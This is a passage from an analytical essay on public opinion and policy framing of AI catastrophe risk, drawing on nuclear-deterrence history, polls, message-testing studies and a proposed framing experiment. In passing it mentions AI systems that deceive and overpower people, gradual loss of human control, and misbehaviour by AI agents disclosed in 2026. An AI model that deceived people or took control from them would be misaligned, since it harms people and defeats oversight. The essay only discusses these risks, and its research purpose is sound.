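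In the payoff table, sabotage might cut the reward for racing alone from 5 points to 2. The proposal's main attraction is that leaders would then do better to hold back if the other side did, even if they thought AI was perfectly safe.

Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that helped to develop nuclear deterrence theory, doubt that the same logic applies to AI. A nuclear attack is obvious, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly hidden, so a country might strike too early or too late. Developers could also spread their work over many sites. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a country to attack first, possibly against a nuclear power. These objections are serious, and the scheme offers even less protection from gradual loss of control. If a country slowly handed its economy over to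 AI, there would be no sudden push for superintelligence to interrupt, and a rival might choose not to intervene.

Dario Amodei combined both messages in a 20,000-word essay in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI might be "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". He feared a shared threat, AI systems that deceive and overpower people, but he also imagined authoritarian states commanding swarms of millions of drones. He argued against helping China's AI industry catch up in the next few years, when he expected the critical systems to arrive.

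The two parts can fit together, since withholding chips from a rival could give a country enough of a lead to slow down without being overtaken. But the rival is likely to see the policy as part of a race, which lowers the trust that restraint depends on. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to the essay, argues that only international cooperation can make AI serve humanity instead of making war worse. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, also observes that Amodei's remedies suit Anthropic's position in the market, and limits on chips for China would hold back its competitors there.

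By September 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on the common threat. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, quotes him as saying that companies must slow the improvement of AI models, which means trying to "coordinate with authoritarian governments". The national-security framing evidently didn't commit him to a race. But politicians may have taken a different message from his earlier essay, since they could quote the part about China without the rest.

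### Fear of nuclear war and arms control

Defenders of the nuclear comparison reply that fear of the bomb produced treaties as well as missiles. Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, uses the comparison to urge countries including the United States and China to agree on international rules (The Guardian, *AI poses ‘Hiroshima’-style threat to humanity without global rules, says Cooper*).

The record supports them up to a point. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the world close to nuclear war, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their leaders and banned most nuclear tests. Treaties limiting missiles followed in 1972. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* credits constant contact between leaders and reliable counts of warheads with keeping the rivalry stable. In the payoff table, both would raise *q*, because each side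 could check that the other was holding back. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from a peak of roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

Some of the useful agreements did not limit weapons. Klyman and Piliero point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the superpowers, which restricted how ships and aircraft behaved near each other and so did not go out of date when the technology changed. The Americans also shared with the Soviet Union a kind of lock that prevents unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, since both sides were safer if both had it. Klyman and Piliero think rivals could share AI safety technology for the same reason.

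However, arms control came late. Hiroshima came seventeen years before the Cuban crisis and forty-two years before the superpowers agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Such delays might be acceptable for a threat that people were sure would build slowly. But Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which would leave no time for them.

The unity that followed the bombing of Hiroshima was brief and achieved little, although several works that Hatz reviews contrast it with today's disagreement about AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to another study in the review, it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance.

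This history supports Garton Ash's pessimism. He is more than 90% sure that AI will cause some kind of disaster, and he cites a Chatham House paper's argument that only a major crisis will lead governments to coordinate. But he fears that even an AI Hiroshima would not bring people together, because companies would still compete for profit and the great powers for advantage.

The same study that explains the Baruch Plan's failure argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons. By then neither could gain much from a few more bombs. Klyman and Piliero think AI differs because its advantages don't level off as those of nuclear weapons do. A country that already had very capable AI might still expect to gain from a better system, and if the harm was slow, its leaders would face no crisis as frightening as the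 Cuban one to make them stop.

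## What surveys and message tests show about AI warnings

Even without a crisis, leaders may respond to voters, and pollsters have been asking voters about AI catastrophe since 2023. Some pollsters used the CAIS statement word for word, including its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Everyone in those polls read the comparison, so the results can't show whether it affected their answers.

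### Agreement with the CAIS statement

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare three surveys that asked people whether they agreed with the statement. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed. In 2024, the Harvard Undergraduate Association surveyed 273 Harvard undergraduates, and about 40% agreed. Kestin and Soares ran the third survey at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Before the event began, 93% of the people they tracked agreed.

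All three groups read the same words, yet agreement ranged from 40% to 93%. Random error in the undergraduate survey is only about six percentage points either way. Some of the gap may come from when each survey was run or whether it offered a neutral answer, but much of it probably reflects who answered. The Harvard event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares co-wrote, and people who attend an event about a book with that title are likely to be worried already. Before anyone spoke, the attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanently disempowers humanity was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

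Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93% to 96%, or two more people, while strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. The median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%, but that exaggerates the change, since 61% of people gave the same answer both times and the mean rose by only six points. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously read or heard a little about the subject raised theirs and none lowered it, whereas none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

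The event may well have changed minds, although people who have just listened to a speaker can feel some pressure to agree with him. But it provides no evidence about the comparison, because the audience was given the same comparison both times and heard an hour of argument about AI in between.

The 70% among voters is no easier to interpret. Some may have already worried about AI and would have agreed with the statement if it had stopped before the word "alongside". Others may never have thought about AI but agreed because the statement also calls nuclear war a priority. Some people agree with most things a pollster reads out. The comparison persuaded only those who would have rejected the shorter sentence and accepted the longer one, and we can't tell from the poll how many there were. The comparison may also have put off voters who think AI is dangerous but far less dangerous than nuclear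 weapons.

Recent polls that didn't mention another threat have found similar levels of worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Earlier that month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The differences between these figures and the 70% in 2023 don't measure the effect of the comparison, because the questions differ and AI changed a great deal in three years. But the newer polls do show that a majority can worry about extinction without the comparison.

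The Quinnipiac poll also found that more people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%). So someone who agrees that AI could threaten human survival is most likely picturing people misusing a tool. A military comparison fits this fairly well, but it may reinforce that picture and draw attention away from dangers that don't involve a human enemy.

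### Rating AI beside war and disease

Each year Chapman University surveys Americans about what they fear. AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, just behind fear of another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Both fears ranked above that of a loved one falling seriously ill or dying, according to Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One* (2026).

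In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 55.3% of Americans feared that their country would get involved in another world war, 52.3% feared biological warfare, 49.2% feared AI replacing people at work, and 19.3% feared catching seasonal flu. The university ranked the fears by the share of people who were afraid or very afraid, but people rated each fear separately and could be very afraid of everything on the list. Nobody chose between AI and war, so this is not the ranking that the CAIS statement asks for. The second and tenth fears were also only six points apart, so a small change in opinion could move an item several places.

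The 2026 results don't support treating people's fears as a priority list for improving the world, although David Brancaccio suggested this when he presented them for Marketplace. Most people who fear AI in politics more than losing a parent would not give up their parent's hospital treatment to pay for AI regulation. Ashley Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, warned that the top ten leaves out much of what the survey found, since some fears had gone down.

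Neither of the AI fears in the top ten is about extinction. Harm to the political process is closer to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to a sudden takeover. That is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to explain the gradual danger, although many respondents were probably thinking of faked videos of politicians.

In a British survey, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked adults to name, without a list to choose from, the three factors most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. AI got 9%, about the same as natural disasters.

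So the British were much more familiar with the two threats in the CAIS statement as causes of extinction than with AI, and a comparison needs a familiar threat to draw on. Climate change, a slow threat that the statement leaves out, was the most familiar of all. The AI figure is now old, and more people would probably name AI after the warnings of 2026. But the survey still shows that results can depend heavily on whether the pollster mentions AI before respondents do.

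### Eighteen messages in competition

Philip Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, which studies what the public thinks about AI. He and his colleagues wanted to find the warnings most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 messages, three on each of six themes.

They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or best-and-worst choice. It works as follows:

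1. The survey shows a respondent four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. The respondent picks the most compelling of the four and the least compelling.
3. The survey repeats this with new sets of four, for 15 questions in all.
4. The researchers combine everybody's choices into a score for each message, and average the three scores for each theme.

Each answer contains a lot of information. If someone shown messages A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. That settles five of the six possible pairs. The 1,063 respondents gave nearly 16,000 such answers, so each message appeared about 3,540 times. In the simplest version of the scoring,

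score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown.

A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.17. A message picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

Making people choose the best and worst messages avoids a common problem with ratings. When people score messages out of ten, a generous person may give everything an eight and a harsh one may give everything a three, so researchers learn little about the messages from either.

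| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across its three messages | Women, and people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Middle | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | Ages 35 to 44 |
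| Existential risk | Lowest | Ages 18 to 24, who placed it fourth of six |

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. Their summary slightly overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, since the youngest adults put two others below it. But people of most ages found a warning about jobs or children more compelling than one about extinction.

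The middling result for weapons is the most relevant to military comparisons. It may mean that a familiar kind of danger makes an AI warning more compelling, though Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security at the time raised the score. But a message about weapons can describe something AI might help people do, without comparing AI to anything. The test varied the messages' themes and their tactics, such as telling a story or citing a consensus, but it did not include the same warning with and without a comparison.

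Forced choice also has limits that more respondents would not remove. The scores only rank the messages against each other, so a message could come first without making anyone keener to act, or come last despite doing so. Adding 18 weaker messages would raise the score of every existential-risk message. Since every respondent saw a mixture of themes and there was no comparison group that saw no messages, the test can't show how many people any message persuaded.

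The test also can't show that people think extinction is unimportant. Someone might fully believe the extinction warning and still choose the one about jobs, because she can imagine writing to her representative about redundancies. People are also not very good at predicting what would make them act. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. That seems inconsistent with the jobs warning coming first in a test about political action.

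Three messages are too few to represent a theme well. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. The existential risk score also depends on just three one-sentence messages, and better-written ones might have scored higher.

### What people did after reading

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial in which different people read about different harms. Its plan, in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to split the sample into eight groups and measure both people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. This design fixes the main weakness of forced choice, because people who read only about extinction don't have to choose between it and other harms, and researchers can compare their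 responses with those of people who read only about jobs.

The results come from a second-hand account by a technology entrepreneur, *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*. Social Change Lab reportedly randomised 3,467 British adults in March 2026 and had registered its analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The account gives these scores for willingness to act:

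| Harm people read about | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index probably sets the best theme to 100 and measures the others against it, since a score of 100 can't mean that everybody was willing to act. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, or that extinction had a seventh of the best theme's effect in practice. An index like this could make a difference of only a few percentage points in actual behaviour look enormous.

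More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention because it takes a little effort and requires a name. But the figure covers all the groups combined, and some people would have signed without reading anything. Anger was reportedly the only emotion that predicted action. This is a correlation, so people already inclined to campaign may be quicker to get angry.

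Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so the result is fairly convincing for the kind of message they tested. The results are less consistent on what works. Jobs came first in the Seismic test but scored far below environmental damage in Britain. However, Seismic did not test an environmental theme, which might well have come first there too.

Social Change Lab's research also seems to show that the issue that worries people most isn't necessarily the one that makes them most willing to act. In the trial, environmental damage did most to make people willing to act. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern in the Lab's research, but this doesn't support its conclusion that warfare is the issue most likely to prompt protest. The two accounts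 may describe different studies, but a campaigner who chose her message from a poll of worries could easily choose the wrong one.

*Money wins quiet fights* cites two public campaigns as further evidence. About 300 people joined a London protest in February 2026 organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, whereas a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a march. People near a data centre also have a specific decision to oppose, and they know which council makes it.

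### Warnings that raise concern

*Money wins quiet fights* also describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, so a campaigner can mention both. Together with the trial, this suggests that a warning about extinction can raise concern but do little to get people to act.

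In one experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI harm, such as a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and the other with statistics on the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the one about a victim raised it more, and readers found it more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only story about a hypothetical future event, so a danger that has never happened can still affect people if the story is about a person.

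Comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war usually refer to millions of deaths at once rather than to a single victim. A campaigner could instead describe one nurse who ran out of masks in March 2020. Gradual loss of control is harder to illustrate through one person. A man whose vote matters a little less each year is a victim of sorts, but his story may not alarm readers.

*UK Compass* surveyed 2,774 British adults in December 2025 and tested five policy messages. As respondents listened, they moved a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive each moment was. The best messages named who was responsible, described a tangible consequence and offered a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a responsible party or a plan did well as people listened, but people liked them much less on reflection. By this standard, the CAIS statement has only a consequence, and mentioning pandemics and nuclear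 war doesn't add a responsible party or a remedy.

British people also described AI in their own words for the survey, and they tended to talk about brains, machines, monsters and fakes, whereas politicians and other elites talked about journeys, races and war. *UK Compass* concludes that persuasion which begins with the policymakers' metaphors never reaches the public. That is stronger than the survey supports, because people can understand a comparison they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The survey does suggest that most people don't already think of AI in terms of war, so a speaker who uses that comparison has to explain more. The British also feared that AI might help make biological weapons or interfere with the control of nuclear ones, but they thought these outcomes less likely than losing their privacy. Reminding them how terrible such weapons are would repeat what they already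 accept without addressing how likely they think these outcomes are.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and explaining instead how people can design AI to serve the public. FrameWorks is an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social problems. Its advice seems to conflict with *UK Compass*, where a message about reining in billionaires appealed to voters on both the left and the populist right, but the two have different aims. Anger at billionaires may win support for a law without helping people understand how AI systems work, and that understanding is closer to what FrameWorks wants. Its warning about inevitable harm also matters for catastrophic risk, because a comparison with nuclear war can leave people feeling that ordinary citizens can do nothing.

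A warning about a slow harm can change policy preferences. The economist Abel Brodeur reports an online experiment in which negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. The messages had nearly the same effect whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Energy use builds up gradually, as greenhouse gases do, and the messages worked without describing a sudden disaster. But people already pay electricity bills and have opinions about climate change, so this harm was much easier to grasp than a loss of control over institutions.

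### A test of the comparison itself

No published experiment appears to have given one group an AI warning with a pandemic or military comparison and another group the same warning without it. One simple experiment could fill this gap. The experiments on crime, climate change and cancer did change the metaphors in this way, but the AI experiments changed the harm, the story or the tone.

Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. Everyone would read the same two sentences, which say that many AI researchers fear AI could cause human extinction or permanently take control away from people, and that the danger may build for years before most people notice. Only the last sentence would vary between groups.

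| Group | Last sentence of the warning |
|---|---|
| No comparison | Reducing this danger should be a global priority. |
| Pandemic | Reducing this danger should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics. |
| War | Reducing this danger should be a global priority alongside preventing nuclear war. |
| Slow threat | Reducing this danger should be a global priority alongside limiting climate change. |

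These are ranking comparisons, like the one in the CAIS statement, but they separate its two threats. Climate change is a sensible choice for the slow threat because so many people in the Rethink Priorities survey named it unprompted. But Americans disagree about it along party lines, so the researchers would have to record each person's party before the test. They should also ask how much people had already heard about AI risk, since people new to the subject changed their views most at the Harvard event.

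Three questions would follow, in this order:

1. **Priority.** Which three of these eight issues should get extra government money next year? AI safety would be one of the eight.
2. **Policy choice.** Which of these should the government do first: agree limits on the most powerful AI with other countries, make companies at home meet safety standards, build more powerful AI than rival countries have, or nothing new?
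3. **Concern.** How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival?

The question about concern comes last because asking about human survival could influence the other two answers. The researchers could borrow wording from existing surveys. For example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people how much they agree that their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduces its sovereignty. Mentioning the loss of sovereignty makes it harder for people to agree out of politeness.

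The policy question is included because concern about AI can lead people to support opposite policies. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support military uses of it, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Some of them may see AI as powerful and want their own side to have it. If the war sentence raised concern by five points but moved people from favoring international limits to favoring a push to build more powerful AI than rivals, a survey that measured only concern would make the sentence look successful, even though somebody who wanted restraint would be better off without it.

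The experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose about half of the group without a comparison are very concerned, and the researchers want to detect a difference of five percentage points. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding one that exists. These requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the five-point difference has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

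For a yes-or-no answer with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half. The variance of the difference between two groups of *n* people is therefore about 2 × 0.25 ÷ *n*. If *d* is the difference to detect, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ d².

With *d* = 0.05, this gives 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group (7.85 is calculated from the unrounded values of 1.96 and 0.84). Because *d* is squared, detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many people.

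| True difference | People per group | People in all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 1,570 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 17,440 |

Reliably detecting a five-point difference takes more people in each group than Seismic had in its whole sample. If Social Change Lab kept to eight equal groups, each had about 430 people, enough to reliably detect a gap of nine or ten points. Five points is a reasonable target because the effects in the later crime experiments were about that size. A comparison with a smaller effect could still matter in a close election, but few campaigners would choose their wording based on an effect that small.

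The researchers have good reasons to recruit more people. With three comparisons to test against the plain warning, the chance of at least one false positive is higher than 5%, and a standard correction raises the number needed to about 2,100 per group. Finding a five-point effect separately among people who resented Covid restrictions and people who approved of them would take about twice that many. The researchers should also ask everyone the same questions a month later, which calls for a larger starting sample because some people will not reply and the effect may have faded.

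The cost would still be modest. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit its participants, or about $8.23 each if the figure covers 1,600 people. At that price, recruiting 6,280 people for the basic version would cost about $52,000.

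## Why public concern about a slow threat may not become a priority

Even if such an experiment found that the war comparison raised concern by five points, AI might not move up voters' list of priorities. Two polls from autumn 2026 show how easy it is to mistake high concern for high priority. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping it under human control. A few weeks later, about eight in ten registered voters said in another AP-NORC poll that lowering the cost of living should be among the next Congress's highest priorities (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

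Those similar figures don't show that people care as much about AI as about grocery prices. The first question was about what matters within AI policy and the second was about what matters to the country, and nobody had to choose between AI and grocery prices.

### AI's place on the list

When voters have to choose one issue, few choose AI. In July 2026 the news outlet Puck (2026) asked them to pick the country's biggest issue from a list, and 29% picked the cost of living while 2% picked AI. Including second choices, the figures were 45% and 4%. AI had scored 1% and 3% in Puck's April poll, so three months of news about it had changed little. On election day in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

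AI also ranks low when people name problems in their own words. In July Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults by telephone for the country's most important problem. The government or poor leadership got 28%, while computers and technology, the category closest to AI, got less than half a percent, or fewer than six people. Technology got no more than 1% in any month from January to July. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland).

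Politicians' staff have noticed that AI is a low priority for voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026 only 6% of senior congressional staffers put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% put inflation there.

The best evidence that concern about AI is becoming a priority comes from Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm. It ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, but AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. By spring, AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion in the firm's polling, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. This rise may well matter in future elections. But guns and abortion were low priorities themselves, each getting only 2% in Puck's July list even with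 second choices included.

These lists probably understate worry about AI somewhat. Someone who fears losing her job to AI may answer "jobs", and pollsters will count that answer under unemployment.

A low ranking does not necessarily mean that a government is neglecting a threat. In Gallup's July poll, 1% named national security, and fewer than half a percent named either a weak military or diseases and viruses, which are close to the threats that people compare AI with. Yet the United States spends roughly a trillion dollars a year on defence. An established threat can keep its place in the budget without public attention, because armies and health agencies have permanent staff who ask for money every year.

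AI has few such defenders inside government. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions mostly decide policy when the public isn't paying attention, and expect the technology lobby to do well under those conditions. So public attention probably matters more for making AI a government priority than for keeping pandemics and war as priorities.

### Harm that lies years away

People usually give a future harm less weight than the same harm today, which economists call discounting. If a harm of size *H* will happen in *t* years, and somebody discounts it at a yearly rate *r*, it counts today as

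H ÷ (1 + r)^t.

A harm of 100 that occurs in 20 years counts as about 55 today if it is discounted at 3% a year (100 ÷ 1.03²⁰), and about 15 at 10% a year.

| Years until a harm of 100 | Weight today at 3% | Weight today at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 91 |
| 5 | 86 | 62 |
| 20 | 55 | 15 |
| 50 | 23 | 1 |

Doubt about whether the harm will happen reduces its weight further. A voter who discounts at 10% and sees only a 5% chance of the harm would give it a weight of 0.7.

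The rates people use in experiments are often higher than 10%. In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), the economist Richard Thaler asked students how much they would need later to give up $15 now. The median answer was $50 for a wait of one year and $100 for ten years. The second answer implies a rate of about 21% a year. At that rate, a harm of 100 in 20 years would count as roughly 2 today. But these were small, imaginary gains. Hardisty and Weber, in *Discounting Future Green* (2009), found that people discount losses less steeply than gains, and AI warnings are about losses.

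*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American counties' votes with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although a dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. This gives politicians little reason to spend on a danger that may arrive after they leave office.

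Comparing AI risk to war or a pandemic might make the harm feel closer, since war language raised urgency about distant climate goals as much as near ones, but it doesn't change when the harm would arrive. An argument that the harm will arrive sooner could have a far larger effect. If a voter who discounts at 10% a year comes to believe that the harm is five years away instead of twenty, the weight they give it rises from 15 to 62 out of 100. If Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, discounting is hardly an obstacle, and the difficulty is persuading people that it could come so soon.

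### Getting used to it

Slow change also alters what people consider normal. In 1995 the fisheries researcher Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the baseline. Each generation saw only its own part of the decline, so a huge loss could look like a series of modest ones.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured how quickly people get used to unusual temperatures. Using more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States, they checked how much people in each county talked about the weather in weeks when temperatures were unusual. People posted less about an unusual temperature after a few years of similar weather. Their idea of normal seemed to come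 from roughly the previous two to eight years.

The posts remained just as negative in tone during extreme temperatures that people had stopped remarking on. So people were still uncomfortable and had not adapted to the weather, but they no longer thought it worth mentioning.

If temperatures rise by 0.03°C a year and people compare each year with five years earlier, they notice a rise of 0.15°C. After fifty years the total rise is 1.5°C, but people still notice only 0.15°C because their baseline has risen too. Moore and colleagues combined their estimate with climate projections and found that the warming people perceive could stay close to zero all century.

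AI systems' abilities change fast enough to be noticeable even to people who compare the present only with the last five years. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 380-fold in that time. People may still get used to particular events, such as the misbehaviour by AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026. The problem of short memory is most serious when people lose influence gradually. A government that listened to its citizens slightly less each year would always look much like the previous year's government, and no instrument measures the decline.

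However, Twitter posts measure what people find worth mentioning, which is closer to salience than to concern. Americans' worry about global warming rose during the years of the study, so people can become more worried about a trend while they stop noticing its daily effects.

### A limited pool of worry

People may have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber made this argument in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), which asked why global warming did not scare people. Part of her evidence was a small study of Argentine farmers. When they considered a forecast of bad weather, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, though the political situation had not changed.

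If Weber was right, putting AI beside pandemics and nuclear war might be self-defeating, because the older threats would use up the worry.

Covid provided a much larger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. If people can only worry about so much at once, the pandemic should have made them less worried about climate change. The researchers found little sign of this, and participants rated climate change as a bigger threat than Covid.

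Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) separated worry from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*. As Covid took over public discussion, people paid less attention to climate change. But those who worried more about Covid did not worry less about climate change. If anything, they worried more, which is the opposite of what a fixed pool of worry would produce. Part of that link could be explained by some people being more anxious than others in general.

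*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments in which extinction warnings did not reduce concern about the harm AI already does. This counts against critics' frequent complaint that such warnings distract people from present harms, and against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among threats. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about extinction. But they saw the warnings only once, so the experiments do not show whether years of talk about extinction would reduce the attention that the news and parliament give to present harms.

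Naming a second threat probably doesn't make people worry less about AI, and worry about one threat may even increase worry about the other. But threats do compete for attention, time and money, because a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has limited sitting days.

The timing of a comparison therefore matters. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led American voters' priorities before the November election. About seven in ten voters wanted Congress to focus on ending the war, according to Sanders and Catalini. If a campaigner had said then that AI deserved the same priority as war, voters would have understood the comparison, but it would also have reminded them of a real war that was more urgent. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a comparison works better before, during or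 after the crisis it refers to.

Weber also described a "single action bias", in which people do one thing about a danger and then feel they have dealt with it. She saw it in American farmers, who tended to adopt one protection against a changing climate and neglect the others. A government might likewise set up an AI institute or hold a summit and regard the matter as settled, even though the danger needs attention for decades.

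### How attention rises and falls

The economist Anthony Downs thought that public attention to many problems follows a predictable course, which he called the issue-attention cycle. His essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) divided it into five stages:

1. The problem exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public hardly notices.
2. A dramatic event or campaign alarms the public, who are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
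3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. They become discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about it, and another issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments created in the second stage often survive.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer much from it, if it came from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it could not hold people's interest for long. Gradual harm from AI meets all three conditions. More than a billion people find AI useful, its makers are among the richest companies in the world, and a slow loss of political influence is dull.

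Public concern about Covid went through the cycle quickly. In April 2020, about 45% of Americans named the virus as the country's most important problem. By July 2026, less than 0.5% named any disease.

The fifth stage offers some hope because institutions created while attention is high can outlast it. The United States created its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, at the height of the enthusiasm Downs was writing about, and the agency has survived many periods of public indifference. A brief peak of attention to AI could therefore have lasting effects if a government used it to create a body with its own staff and budget, but would be much less useful if it led only to speeches.

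Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue up the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland counts an event as focusing only if it is rare, does harm or shows that harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska in March 1989. It passed a law within a year and a half of the spill.

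Public interest in AI has already followed this pattern on a small scale. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the CAIS statement and after the first international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. Searching takes little effort and commits nobody to anything, but news of these deaths led people to look up regulation when a warning of extinction from hundreds of experts had not.

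Gradual loss of control cannot produce a focusing event, because nothing sudden happens. Campaigners could only use an event caused by a different AI harm, and the resulting law would probably address that harm. Laws to protect teenagers from chatbots, for example, would do nothing to preserve citizens' influence over a state that no longer needs their taxes.

### Covid and Three Mile Island

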